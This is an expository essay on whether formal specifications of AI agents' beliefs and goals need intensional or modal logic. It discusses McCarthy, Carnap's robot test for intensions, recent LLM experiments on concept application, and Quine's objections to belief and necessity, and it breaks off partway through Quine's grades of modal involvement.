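# Do formal specifications of AI agents' beliefs and goals need intensional or modal vocabulary?

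## What do "extensional", "intensional" and "modal" mean?

A formal specification of an agent is a set of statements, in some logical or mathematical language, about what the agent knows, believes or wants. AI researchers write such statements so that a program can reason about people and other programs. Logicians write them to work out what follows from a report of someone's beliefs. Both face the problem that equals, which can always replace each other in ordinary mathematics, often cannot in sentences about knowledge and desire. The logician Gottlob Frege described this problem in 1892, and people still disagree about whether it calls for a special kind of language.

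The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, illustrates the problem with an example that suits AI. Pat knows Mike's telephone number. Mary has the same number, but Pat does not know this. If Pat dials Mike's number, he also dials Mary's. But it does not follow that Pat knows Mary's number, and he could not give it if asked. Although the two numbers are the same, we can replace "Mike's telephone number" with "Mary's telephone number" only in the sentence about dialing, not in the sentence about knowing.

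McCarthy cared about this because a program that has to telephone someone must reason about who knows the number. A program that made the bad inference would ask Pat for Mary's number. He thought the problem would come up in any system that represents beliefs, knowledge, desires or necessity, whether it stores information as sentences or procedures.

### Extension, intension and the substitution tests

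The extension of an expression is what it picks out. A name or description picks out an object, a predicate such as "is a dog" picks out the set of things it applies to, and a sentence picks out its truth value. If Mike and Mary share the telephone number 333-3333, then "Mike's telephone number" and "Mary's telephone number" have the same extension.

The intension of an expression is the condition that fixes its extension in each possible case. For "Mike's telephone number", the condition is roughly that the number belongs to Mike. "Mary's telephone number" has the same extension while they share a line, but it would pick out a different number if Mary moved out and got her own, so the two intensions differ. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the idea mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains that, on his approach, an intension is in effect a function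 that takes a possible state of affairs and returns an extension. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures as things are, but their intensions differ because some possible states of affairs include featherless bipeds who are not human.

A language is extensional if replacing an expression with another that has the same extension never changes a sentence's truth value. An intensional context is a position in a sentence where such a replacement can change the truth value.

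For names and descriptions, McCarthy's case supplies both results. The blank in "Pat dialed ..." passes, and the blank in "Pat knows ..." fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives an example for predicates in which John's only pets are two dogs. The predicates "is one of John's dogs" and "is one of John's pets" therefore apply to the same animals. Replacing "dogs" with "pets" in the false sentence "Not all John's dogs are mammals" leaves it false. But the same replacement makes the true sentence "Necessarily, all John's dogs are mammals" false, since John could have had a canary.

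The test for sentences is the most demanding, because all true sentences have the same extension. "All John's dogs are mammals" and "Mary has the same telephone number as Mike" are both true, so either can replace the other in an extensional context. The context "It is not the case that ..." passes the test, because both results are false. "Pat believes that ..." fails, because Pat may believe the first sentence but not the second. If belief passed this test, anyone who believed one truth would believe every truth, and the same would hold for falsehoods.

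Given weak assumptions, anything that passes one of these tests passes the others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine*. Quine, the best-known critic of intensional language, did not use the test for names because his preferred notation has no names. He rewrote names as descriptions and then eliminated the descriptions by further analysis.

First-order logic is the standard extensional logic. Its vocabulary consists of names, predicates, an identity sign, connectives such as "not" and "if", and the quantifiers "all" and "some", which range over objects. To interpret a first-order language, one chooses a set of objects, then assigns an object to each name and a set of objects (or of pairs, triples and so on) to each predicate. These choices and a sentence's form determine its truth value. Intensions play no part, so replacing an expression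 with another that has the same extension never changes the truth value. This suited the logic's original purpose, which was to model mathematical reasoning.

It suits Pat less well. The obvious first-order rendering of his situation is:

- knows(pat, telephone(mike))
- telephone(mary) = telephone(mike)
- therefore, knows(pat, telephone(mary))

The inference is valid but the conclusion is false, so either the logic or the first line's translation of the English has to change. McCarthy kept the logic and let "knows" relate Pat to a concept of the number. The more common response has been to add modal operators.

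### Operators, predicates and scope

A modal operator is a symbol that attaches to a sentence to form a new sentence and is not a truth function. The standard example is "necessarily", usually written □, and another is "Pat believes that". "It is not the case that" also forms new sentences from sentences, but it is not a modal operator because it is a truth function.

A predicate attaches to a name to form a sentence, while an operator attaches directly to a sentence. Necessity can be expressed either way. *Quine on necessity, extensionality, and essentialism*, a set of notes on Quine's views, gives an example of each. In "Nec '9>5'", "Nec" is a predicate applied to the quotation-mark name of a sentence, and in "Nec 9>5" it is an operator applied to the sentence itself. Belief can also be expressed either way, by putting the operator "Pat believes that" in front of a sentence or by using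 "believes" as a relation between Pat and some object, which might be a sentence or a proposition. "Modal", in the sense that matters here, therefore describes an expression's grammar, while "intensional" describes how it behaves under substitution.

Halbach observes in *On the Benefits of a Reduction of Modal Predicates to Modal Operators* that modal operators don't need propositions as objects and avoid paradoxes to which modal predicates are prone. But Halbach and Welch point out in *Necessities and necessary truths* that an operator gives no straightforward way to say in first-order logic that all laws of physics are necessary. A specification of an agent would have the same problem with "Joe believes everything Pat told him", because "everything" has to range over things believed, and an operator doesn't provide such objects.

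What operators do bring is a neat way to mark scope. Lenta (2023), in *Sources of hyperintensionality*, takes the sentence "The number of my fingers is necessarily even" and gives it two readings, where N is the number of the speaker's fingers:

- □∃x(N = x ∧ even(x))
- ∃x(N = x ∧ □even(x))

The upper formula means that it is necessary that the speaker has an even number of fingers. This is false, because people lose fingers. It is the de dicto reading, in which the attitude or modality applies to a claim as worded. The lower formula means that ten, the number N happens to be, is necessarily even. This is true. It is the de re reading, in which the attitude or modality applies to a particular thing, however anyone describes it.

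Attitudes show the same split. When McCarthy wrote, astronomers counted nine planets. Kepler did not know that the number of planets is composite, but he did know that nine, which by that count is the number of planets, is composite. Similarly, one can say, with some strain, that Pat knows a number that is in fact Mary's, though he knows it as Mike's. A designer may want the de re reading to predict whose telephone will ring, and the de dicto reading to predict what Pat will answer when someone asks him for Mary's number.

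"Want" can display another mark of intensionality besides failed substitution. A person who wants a sloop may want one particular boat, or may just want "mere relief from slooplessness", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*. In the second case there is no particular sloop that the person wants, so one cannot always infer from "she wants a sloop" that there is something she wants.

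### Two easily confused neighbors

Intentionality, with a "t", is aboutness. Beliefs have it, and so do names, maps and gas gauges. An intention in the everyday sense, a plan to do something, is only one example of a state that has it. In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed using intensionality, with an "s", as the test for intentionality. On his proposal, a sentence reports something mental if replacing a term in it with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true.

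The test gives wrong results in both directions. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a blue line on a map represents a certain river. The sentence is plainly about aboutness, but it seems to contain no intensional context. Some reports of perception are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary saw Ajar, whether or not they knew that "Ajar" was another name for Gary.

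Substitution can fail even in sentences that aren't about anyone's mind. Speaks uses the terms "cordate" (a creature with a heart) and "renate" (a creature with kidneys), which philosophers usually assume apply to the same animals. The sentence "Mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they are cordates" is true, but replacing "cordates" with "renates" makes it false.

An argument from substitution can show that a specification contains an intensional context, but not that the specification describes a mind. The context may come from a "because" or a law of nature. And some facts about an agent, such as which objects are in front of its camera, may be easy to state in extensional language.

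Another related term, "hyperintensional", describes contexts in which replacing an expression with even a necessarily equivalent one can change whether the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job application. "You have 40% chances of succeeding" and "You have 60% chances of failing" are true in exactly the same possible cases, but people are more inclined to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first. Proper names raise the same problem. Cicero and Tully were the same man, and on the usual view of names this holds in every possible case. But Tom can know that Cicero denounced Catiline without knowing that Tully did.

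Carnap's functions are enough to separate the two descriptions in the telephone puzzle, because Mike and Mary could have had different numbers and so the descriptions have different intensions. The functions are not enough to separate "Cicero" from "Tully", since the two names have the same intension.

"Intensional context" has a narrower and a broader use. In the narrower use, it is a position where expressions with the same intension can be exchanged without changing the truth value, and the entry on hyperintensionality defines intensional operators this way. Speaks observes that most writers also call belief reports intensional, although swapping expressions with the same intension can change a report's truth value. The definition given earlier follows this broader use, in which every hyperintensional context is also intensional.

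### Three places where intensionality can sit

A specification can be extensional in one sense but not in another, because the term may describe its grammar, the objects it quantifies over, or its metalanguage (the language used to state what its sentences mean).

Ordinary modal logic has intensional grammar. Substitution fails in the sentence about John's dogs when □ is put in front of it. But the usual theory of what □ means, which treats "necessarily" as "in every possible world", can be stated without □. Menzel (2013), in *The Extensionality of Possible World Semantics*, writes it in first-order logic, with predicates for being a world and for being true at a world. Let P stand for "is one of John's pets" and M for "is a mammal". Then □∀x(Px → Mx) is true if and only if, for every world w, everything that exists in w and is in the extension of P at w is also in the extension of M at w.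 Every substitution test succeeds in this first-order language, although the modal sentences themselves remain intensional.

Whether the metalanguage is extensional depends on what a world is. If "world" is a basic term, or if worlds are large concrete things, the account above stays extensional. Some philosophers instead define a world as a certain kind of possible situation. Menzel shows in *Supplement to Possible Worlds* (2013) that writing this definition into the truth condition brings □ and ◇ ("possibly") back into the theory meant to explain them.

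McCarthy's specification adds concepts to the objects it describes, whereas ordinary modal logic adds non-extensional operators to the language. His predicates and functions are all, as he wrote, "entirely extensional in the underlying logic". Two distinct concepts can be concepts of one telephone number, so his theory distinguishes things that a theory of numbers alone would treat as the same. Whether this counts as doing without intensions depends on whether the objection to them was about grammar or ontology.

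The philosopher Daniel Nolan, in a passage that Lenta quotes, classifies phenomena by the language needed to capture them. Running might be extensional, necessity intensional and belief hyperintensional. He also holds that possible worlds are intensional entities even when the theory describing them is extensional. An extensionalist can reply that if a first-order theory captures the phenomenon, intensional language was not needed. The two positions partly address different questions, since Nolan classifies the subject matter and the extensionalist classifies sentences.

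### Three readings of "require"

"Require" is just as ambiguous. On an expressive reading, the claim that specifications of belief require intensional vocabulary means that some fact about an agent cannot be stated without it. That claim is about languages, and one can in principle settle it by producing a translation or proving that none exists. A single awkward sentence, such as the one about Pat, proves little because it rules out only the obvious translation.

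On a definitional reading, the claim is that belief and desire cannot be defined in non-intensional terms, such as those for behavior or physical states. Quine granted something close to this when he wrote that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary" by explaining its words in other terms. His "intentional", with a "t", refers to the mental vocabulary itself. One can accept the definitional claim and still reject the expressive one, because a first-order theory may contain an undefined predicate "believes" governed by axioms, much as geometry leaves the notion of a point undefined.

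On a practical reading, to say that a vocabulary is needed means that the alternative exists but is too slow or unwieldy to use. Such claims depend on the task and the available software, and they can favor either side. McCarthy's practical arguments were for first-order logic. Many problem-solving programs of the 1970s already used it. His notation also keeps statements that don't involve knowledge in their usual form, so a program for which knowledge is a small part of the problem can leave its other formulas unchanged.

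## What did Carnap mean by an intension, and how could a robot have one?

Carnap gave logicians the idea of an intension as a function, but he at first denied that there were any intensional statements. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), he defended a thesis of extensionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* explains, he held that one can always replace a term for a concept with a term for its extension without changing a statement's truth value.

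Carnap had an answer to apparent failures of substitution. *Carnap's and Quine's Debate on Semantic Austerity* (Stein, 2019) discusses his contrast between "7 is an odd number" and someone's report of having just had the thought of 7. Carnap took the report to be about the sense of the sign "7", roughly what the sign brings to mind, not the number. So the report can't show that substitution fails in statements about the number. Fifty years later, McCarthy made a similar move when he appealed to concepts of telephone numbers.

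Carnap weakened the thesis in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). There he built Language I for mathematicians who accept that something exists only if they can construct an example, and Language II for classical mathematics. He declined to call either one correct. "In logic, there are no morals", he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology*). Under his principle of tolerance, anyone may choose a form of language, provided they state its rules exactly. He meant the principle as a policy, not a claim to be proved.

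If many languages are permissible, it makes little sense to say that "the" language of science is extensional. Carnap's new thesis was that for every intensional language, we can construct an extensional language that it translates into. He called this a conjecture, because there might be kinds of intensional sentences that nobody had examined. His evidence was a method for translating the familiar kinds. For example, "A ∨ ¬A is necessary" becomes "'A ∨ ¬A' is analytic", which replaces the necessity operator with a predicate of sentences. Statements about sentences can in turn be coded as statements of arithmetic, which is extensional.

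Quine later recalled with regret that in the 1930s "Carnap came to welcome intensions increasingly". Stein gives two reasons for the change. Carnap thought he could talk about intensions without committing himself to a realm of abstract entities, and that he could give behavioral criteria for identifying them. The change was smaller than Quine's remark suggests, since in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), his main work on intensions, Carnap still did not know whether an extensional language could express all of science. He expected intensional languages to have simpler expressions but more complicated rules than extensional ones, and he left open which kind would be more efficient overall, so the remaining question for him was largely whether intensional languages were needed in practice.

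### Necessity as truth in every state-description

The central device of Carnap's *Meaning and Necessity* is the state-description, which contains, for each atomic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation, and nothing else. An atomic sentence applies a predicate to named individuals and contains no connectives or quantifiers. A state-description thus describes one complete way things could be, as far as the language can express it.

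A language with only two atomic sentences, H ("Mike is home") and M ("Mary is home"), has four state-descriptions. In general, a language with n atomic sentences has 2ⁿ.

| State-description | H | M | H ∨ ¬H | N(H) | N(H ∨ ¬H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 = {H, M} | true | true | true | false | true |
| s2 = {H, ¬M} | true | false | true | false | true |
| s3 = {¬H, M} | false | true | true | false | true |
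| s4 = {¬H, ¬M} | false | false | true | false | true |

N is Carnap's necessity operator, equivalent to □. His rule is that N(A) holds in a state-description if and only if A holds in every state-description. H is false in s3 and s4, so N(H) is false in every state-description, even s1 and s2, where Mike is home. "Mike is home or Mike is not home" holds in all four state-descriptions, so it is necessary in all four.

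If Mike and Mary are both home, s1 describes the actual situation, and H, M and H ∨ ¬H are all true, so they have the same extension. But they hold in different sets of state-descriptions, which Carnap called their ranges. H has the range {s1, s2}, M has {s1, s3} and H ∨ ¬H has all four. Two sentences have the same intension exactly when they have the same range, so these three have different intensions. N(H ∨ ¬H) is true, and it stays true if we replace H ∨ ¬H with M ∨ ¬M, which has the same range, but becomes false if we replace it with H.

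Names and predicates get intensions in the same way, with state-descriptions as the possible cases. Carnap called the intension of a name or description an "individual concept" and the intension of a predicate a "property".

The system has two limits that matter for agents. First, N expresses only logical truth. Because atomic sentences are independent, some state-description contains "Rex is a dog" along with the negation of "Rex is an animal", so "if Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal" is not N-true. In 1952 Carnap proposed excluding such cases with extra rules, which he called meaning postulates. Second, N always covers every state-description. An operator for Pat's beliefs would have to cover only those compatible with what Pat believes, and Carnap had no relation that selects them. He recognized that belief needed something else, since a person can believe one sentence and not another with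 the same range. He proposed a stricter condition, intensional isomorphism, which depends on how sentences are built from their parts.

Carnap argued that an extensional metalanguage was enough for his semantics, as it can be for the possible-worlds account of □. Hintikka (1973), in *Carnap's Semantics in Retrospect*, notes that Carnap later sketched a "translation of a modal language into an extensional language". Carnap wanted to permit intensional grammar, but he did not argue that anyone had to use it.

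### Horses and unicorns

Quine doubted that these definitions, however exact, corresponded to anything in how people actually use words, and he asked for behavioral criteria. Carnap replied in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955).

Carnap imagined a linguist who knows no German and studies the speech of one man, Karl. Everyone in the dispute agreed that the linguist could find the extension of a word such as "Hund" (dog), though fallibly, as in any science. The linguist points at things and sorts them by whether Karl applies the word, refuses to apply it, or won't commit himself.

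But many properties can have the same extension. Suppose one linguist translates "Pferd" as "horse" and another translates it as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, the two English phrases apply to the same things. Even if Karl responded to every object in the world, his responses would fit both translations equally well.

According to what Carnap called the extensionalist thesis, the linguist has nothing left to discover and may prefer the simpler entry, but neither entry is right or wrong. Carnap attributed this view to Quine, who had written that until someone defines synonymy there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". Carnap defended the intensionalist thesis, according to which each entry is an empirical hypothesis about Karl that his use of language can confirm or disconfirm.

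To test the two entries, the linguist shows Karl a picture of a unicorn, or describes one, perhaps as a thing like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, and asks whether he would call it a "Pferd". A yes supports "horse or unicorn", and a no supports "horse". The linguist only has to present a case and leave open whether anything fits it, which doesn't require the word "possible" or any other modal term.

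Carnap's other example is harder for the extensionalist. "Einhorn" (unicorn) and "Kobold" (goblin) both have the empty set as their extension. If a translation only had to preserve extension, a dictionary that swapped the translations of these two words would be as accurate as the usual one. Carnap asked whether an ordinary person who had learned both languages without a dictionary would accept the swap.

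This is a good argument against the thesis as Carnap stated it, because Karl's answers about unicorns are data that the extension leaves out. But such answers may not settle every case. Carnap expected Karl to hesitate over creatures halfway between a man and a dog, or a man and a hawk, and concluded that "Mensch" (human being) has a sharp extension but a vague intension. Karl has never had to decide such cases, so in Carnap's view he doesn't completely understand the word.

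### The robot with three input organs

Carnap used these tests to define the intension of a predicate for a speaker as the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate to it. To have an intension for "Pferd" is therefore to have a disposition to respond in certain ways if asked.

There are two ways to find out whether something has a disposition, which Carnap illustrated with a car that can accelerate at a certain rate. One can drive the car and measure, or one can study its engine and calculate. For Karl only the first was practicable, because nobody in 1955 could calculate a man's answers from the state of his nervous system. So Carnap replaced Karl with a robot whose blueprint the investigator possesses. It has three input organs:

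- A is a visual organ, to which the investigator presents an object.
- B takes a description of a kind of object, written in the robot's language, for instance on a punched card.
- C takes the predicate under test.

The investigator uses A and B one at a time. If he presents a horse at A and "Pferd" at C, the robot has to determine whether the word applies to the animal. If he enters a description at B instead, the robot has to determine whether the word applies to anything that fits the description. It can affirm or deny this, or abstain if what it sees or reads does not settle the question.

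The behavioral method resembles the study of Karl. The investigator presents objects at A until the robot's words for, say, colors and shapes are reasonably clear, then uses those words to write cards for B. A card must not contain the predicate at C, because the investigator would then be assuming what the test is meant to establish.

The investigator can calculate the robot's answers from the blueprint. Ideally, the calculation gives a general result: for some properties G₁ and G₂, the robot affirms "Pferd" if and only if the description at B logically implies G₁, and denies it if and only if the description logically implies G₂. The boundary of the intension lies somewhere between G₁ and G₂. Carnap considered this method more powerful than testing the robot, because a finite series of trials never yields such a statement about every possible card.

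The investigator can also calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn at A, although no one can show the robot a real one. The calculation uses optics and mechanics, but no facts of zoology.

Things that break a law of physics are harder to handle, as Carnap showed with the example of iron. The robot has iron cogwheels, which might melt unless iron is solid at 60 °F, so the investigator needs that law to calculate what the robot will do. Now suppose the investigator wants to know whether some predicate R applies, for the robot, to liquid iron at 60 °F. The premise "a liquid iron body at 60 °F is presented at A" contradicts the law. Everything follows from a contradiction, including both that the robot affirms R and that it denies R, so the calculation is worthless. Dropping the law would not help, because the investigator needs it to predict how the machine will run.

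Input B avoids the contradiction because its premise is that someone inserts a card with the words "liquid iron body with the temperature of 60 °F", which violates no law of nature. The robot reasons from the description on the card. If it concludes that such a body is R, then liquid iron at 60 °F falls within R's intension.

This works only if the robot does not apply the law to the card. If it had stored the law and used it as a premise, it would run into the same contradiction as the investigator. Carnap stipulated that the robot makes purely logical deductions from the description alone, whereas the linguist has to persuade Karl to set aside the laws he believes in. The procedure therefore depends on a distinction between what a speaker means by a word and what the speaker believes about the world. Carnap could build that distinction into a robot, but whether it exists in people was part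 of his dispute with Quine.

### What the answers can establish

Carnap thought the robot example showed that intensions are not private mental items. If a machine can have them, the concept of intension "does not have the psychologistic character of the traditional concept of meaning".

The evidence still consists of answers that the robot would give, including answers to cards that no one ever inserts. Quine argued that even all possible observations of speech would leave translation indeterminate. Hintikka replied that Quine counted only observations that someone could have made in the actual course of events. He thought this standard was so strict that it cast doubt on dispositional terms in general, including some that Quine used.

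Hintikka objected that Carnap's test varied the object but not its surroundings. Whether a flea of a given size is a big flea depends on the other fleas, so it can be big in one possible world and not in another. To find the intension of "big flea", one has to know how a speaker would apply the term across whole situations. The criticism is fair, though a long enough card at B could describe the other fleas too.

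The investigator has to write down the robot's answers, which form a function from pairs of inputs to "affirm", "deny" or "abstain", and a function is an extensional object. "Logically implies" relates one description to another, so it can be a predicate of expressions instead of an operator. The word "would" is harder to express in extensional terms. Carnap's argument supports the claim that intensions are testable, but it gives no reason to think a specification of the robot must contain intensional contexts.

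### A language model in the robot's place

In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Bradley Allen, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, proposes building the robot from a large language model, a program trained on text to produce likely continuations of it. Allen keeps the definition of an intension as a function from possible worlds. A prompt gives the model a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model outputs whether the individual is in the concept's extension.

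The match with Carnap is looser than Allen suggests. He says Carnap's investigator gives the robot a definition, but organ C receives only a predicate, and the investigator is trying to find out the condition for applying it. Allen's setup tests how well a model applies a condition it is given. The setup also has no counterpart to organ A. Carnap's investigator connects words to visible objects before using them on cards, whereas a model that works only with text has no such first step.

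In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen had GPT-4 apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman" in October 2023. He tested each definition on 100 items from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half the items fell under the concept according to Wikidata. For each item, the model wrote a short argument and then answered "positive" or "negative". Agreement with Wikidata, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.92 and 0.96 for all six definitions. The model disagreed with Wikidata 18 times in total, and Allen, who was the only judge, attributed 12 of these disagreements to errors in Wikidata.

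The scores are high, but they compare only extensions, because the items were real entries in a database. Carnap wanted to know about intensions, and no set of real animals could have separated the intension of "horse" from that of "horse or unicorn".

One definition also gives reason to doubt that GPT-4 applied the condition it was given. The International Astronomical Union's final definition of 2006 requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Only eight known planets do, so a strict application would have rejected most of the fifty in Allen's sample. GPT-4 rejected one. It presumably treated "the Sun" as "its star" or relied on its existing associations with the word "planet". Allen's prompt instructed GPT-4 to use only the information in the definition, which turns Carnap's separation of meaning from belief into an instruction. Allen acknowledged that he had not tested the instruction's effect.

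He acknowledged two further departures from Carnap. First, the prompt required a yes or no answer, with "negative" as the answer when in doubt, so the model could not abstain. Second, the prompt had no input for a description of a possible world, so the procedure did not yet compute an intension by his own definition. He proposed adding the world as a further input.

Agreement was lower in a broader test. Allen and Groth (2024), in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, tried seven models on 20 classes from Wikidata and 19 from CaLiGraph, a database extracted automatically from Wikipedia. A version of GPT-4 did best, with kappas of 0.66 on Wikidata and 0.79 on CaLiGraph; the lowest kappas were 0.24 and 0.09. One of the two researchers examined the 213 cases where GPT-4 disagreed with a database and attributed 41% to the database, 30% to the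 model's reasoning and 29% to inadequate descriptions.

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) prompted a model twice about each statement, once to verify it and once to refute it. If the model could do neither, they treated the result as a gap in its knowledge, much like the robot's abstention. One model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492. On two sets of factual questions, the method scored about six percentage points higher on a standard accuracy measure than asking for a single verdict, but it left some questions unanswered.

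Unlike Carnap's robot, the model in this method can also both verify and refute the same statement. In ordinary logic, such a contradiction would imply every statement, so Allen and colleagues used a paraconsistent logic, in which it does not. In a trial with 940 statements about the safety of medicines, their program found 92 contradictions and could still reason about the rest.

A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, while Carnap's definition assumes a settled disposition. The researchers supplied some of the stability themselves by taking a majority vote over repeated answers and storing the result, so that it could not change during a proof. The stored answer may not describe a condition that the model was following.

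Having the blueprint helps less than Carnap hoped. Anyone with a model's numerical parameters can calculate its answer to a card, but only by running the model, which yields one answer at a time, as the behavioral method does. Carnap wanted a general statement of the condition under which the robot affirms, and that cannot be read directly from the parameters.

Allen's proposal also depends, as he says, on trusting that a model captures the meaning of a concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that it can't, because words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and language models don't plausibly have such intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues instead that the conventions of a language give words their meaning, even for human speakers, so a chatbot's output can be meaningful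 although the chatbot is not a cognitive agent. Carnap's definition requires only dispositions, so anyone defending it would have to reject the demand for intentions. But the convention view doesn't help much in finding out what a model believes, because it allows output to be meaningful without a mind behind it.

### From predicates to beliefs

Carnap restricted the robot test to predicates for observable properties, such as "blue" and "horse", so it does not cover "believes" or "wants". A speaker's grasp of a word is also different from a belief. For example, two robots could give the same answer for every card about horses while only one of them believed that there was a horse in the stable.

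As a first approximation, *Meaning and Necessity* had said that John believes that D if he is disposed to assent to some sentence, in some language, that expresses the proposition that D. Hintikka listed several problems with this criterion. John may misunderstand the sentence and assent to something he doesn't believe. A dog has beliefs but assents to no sentences. And to apply the criterion, we must already know what proposition each sentence expresses, and that may depend on what its speakers believe.

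Hintikka suggested looking instead at how John reacts to situations. John would react one way in a world compatible with his beliefs and another way in a world incompatible with them. This test would also apply to dogs, but Hintikka conceded that no single, easily described reaction distinguishes the two cases, and concluded that belief must be a theoretical term. According to Ambrus, in *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei*, Carnap had reached a similar view by 1954–55, when he regarded belief as a theoretical construct whose meaning no set of statements about stimuli and behavior could fully specify.

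We can learn even less about the robot's goals from its answers. The robot matches descriptions to words, and two robots could match every description identically even if one was built to protect horses and the other to hunt them.

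## Why did Quine want belief and necessity kept out of scientific theory?

Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that science at its most careful should do without belief and necessity. By science he meant an idealized theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes as all our best knowledge rewritten in first-order logic, with quantifiers that range only over physical objects and sets.

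Quine had two objections, one grammatical and one about explanation. "Believes that" and "necessarily" disrupt substitution and quantification, so anyone who reasons with them as though they were ordinary vocabulary will draw false conclusions. Even with the grammar in order, Quine doubted that talk of beliefs and necessities would help a science explain anything. Repairing the grammar doesn't answer this doubt, though someone who shares it may still need the grammar to work.

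### Ralph and Ortcutt

"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean two things, which Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, wrote like this:

- ∃x(Ralph believes that x is a spy)
- Ralph believes that ∃x(x is a spy)

The upper formula gives what Quine called the relational sense, in which there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy and could report to the police. The lower formula gives the notional sense, in which Ralph merely believes that there are spies, as most people do, and has no one to report.

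In the upper formula, a quantifier outside the belief context binds a variable inside it. Logicians call this quantifying in, and Quine told a story to show why he distrusted it. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a respected gray-haired man, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

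If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy, we have to accept that he believes this while sincerely denying the sentence "Bernard J. Ortcutt is a spy." We can avoid this odd result by letting the answer depend on the description, so that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy but does not believe that the man at the beach is a spy. But Quine thought these reports could both be true only if neither of them, taken as a whole, was about Ortcutt. In his terms, the belief context is referentially opaque. The formula with the outside quantifier then fails, because its variable stands for a man and not for a description of a man. We can't say whether the man himself satisfies "Ralph believes that x is a spy" until we say how Ralph is thinking of him.

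Quine was not willing to give up "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy". He briefly considered distinguishing two senses of "believes". One would be opaque, and the other would allow quantifying in, at the price of letting Ralph believe what he sincerely denies. As Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, points out, he dropped this proposal almost at once. He preferred a single sense of belief that can relate different numbers of things:

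- Believes(Ralph, the proposition that Ortcutt is a spy)
- Believes(Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt)

The two-place form relates Ralph to a proposition, while the three-place form relates Ralph, an attribute and a man. We can't substitute terms inside the name of a proposition or attribute, but in the three-place form "Ortcutt" stands outside any such name, so we can replace it with another name for the same man or with a variable. This gives Quine the following verdicts on the story:

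| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | true |
| Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy | true |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | false |
| ∃x(Ralph believes that x is a spy) | nonsense |
| Believes(Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt) | true |
| Believes(Ralph, not being a spy, Ortcutt) | true |
| ∃x Believes(Ralph, being a spy, x) | true |

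Ralph now believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of him that he is not. Quine did not regard this as a contradiction in Ralph's beliefs, because Quine refused to combine the two into a single belief that Ortcutt both is and is not a spy.

The same notation covers beliefs and aims that concern the agent itself. "Someone believes he is Napoleon" becomes ∃w Believes(w, being Napoleon, w). "Someone is hunting lions" needs the same notation even when the hunter has no particular lion in mind, because his aim is that he himself should find a lion. So a specification that some robot wants to recharge itself already involves quantifying in.

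The table relies on a step that Quine called exportation, which leads from the two-place form to the three-place form. From "Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy", Quine inferred that Ralph believes not being a spy of that man, and so of Ortcutt. As a general rule, exportation allows inferences that it shouldn't. Suppose Ralph suspects nobody, but believes that there are spies and that no two of them are equally tall. He will then believe that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is a shortest spy, exportation lets us infer that Ralph believes a particular person to be a spy, which erases the difference between suspecting someone and believing that there are spies. The rule needs a further condition, perhaps that Ralph has seen the man, but Quine came to doubt that anyone could supply a clear standard for when exportation is allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia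 of Philosophy, he abandoned three-place belief in the late 1960s for this reason, though he kept the two-place kind as a relation to a quoted sentence.

Crawford finds two gaps in the argument that led Quine to the repair. Quine assumes, without giving a reason, that nobody can sincerely deny a sentence and also believe what it says. He also infers that the report does not relate Ralph to any man because we cannot swap the descriptions. This doesn't follow, since a report may connect Ralph to Ortcutt and also convey how Ralph thinks of him. These are good objections to Quine's diagnosis, but the repair is still useful. Anyone who reasons about Ralph has to keep track of which positions in a sentence allow substitution, and the three-place predicate does this in ordinary first-order grammar. The drawback is that the theory now mentions propositions and attributes.

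### The number of planets

Quine was harder on necessity than on belief. His best-known example uses the old count of nine planets:

- 9 is necessarily greater than 7.
- The number of planets is 9.
- Therefore, the number of planets is necessarily greater than 7.

The premises seem true and the conclusion false, since there might have been only five planets.

In a paper of 1953, Quine sorted uses of "necessarily" into three grades of "modal involvement". Keskinen (2012), in *Quine on Objects and De Re Modality*, and Divers (2017), in *De Re Modality in the Late 20th Century*, both go through them. With "9 > 7" as the example, they are:

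1. "9 > 7" is necessary. Here "is necessary" is a predicate of a sentence.
2. □(9 > 7). Here □ is an operator on a complete sentence.
3. ∃x□(x > 7). Here □ applies to an incomplete sentence, and a quantifier outside □ binds the variable inside.

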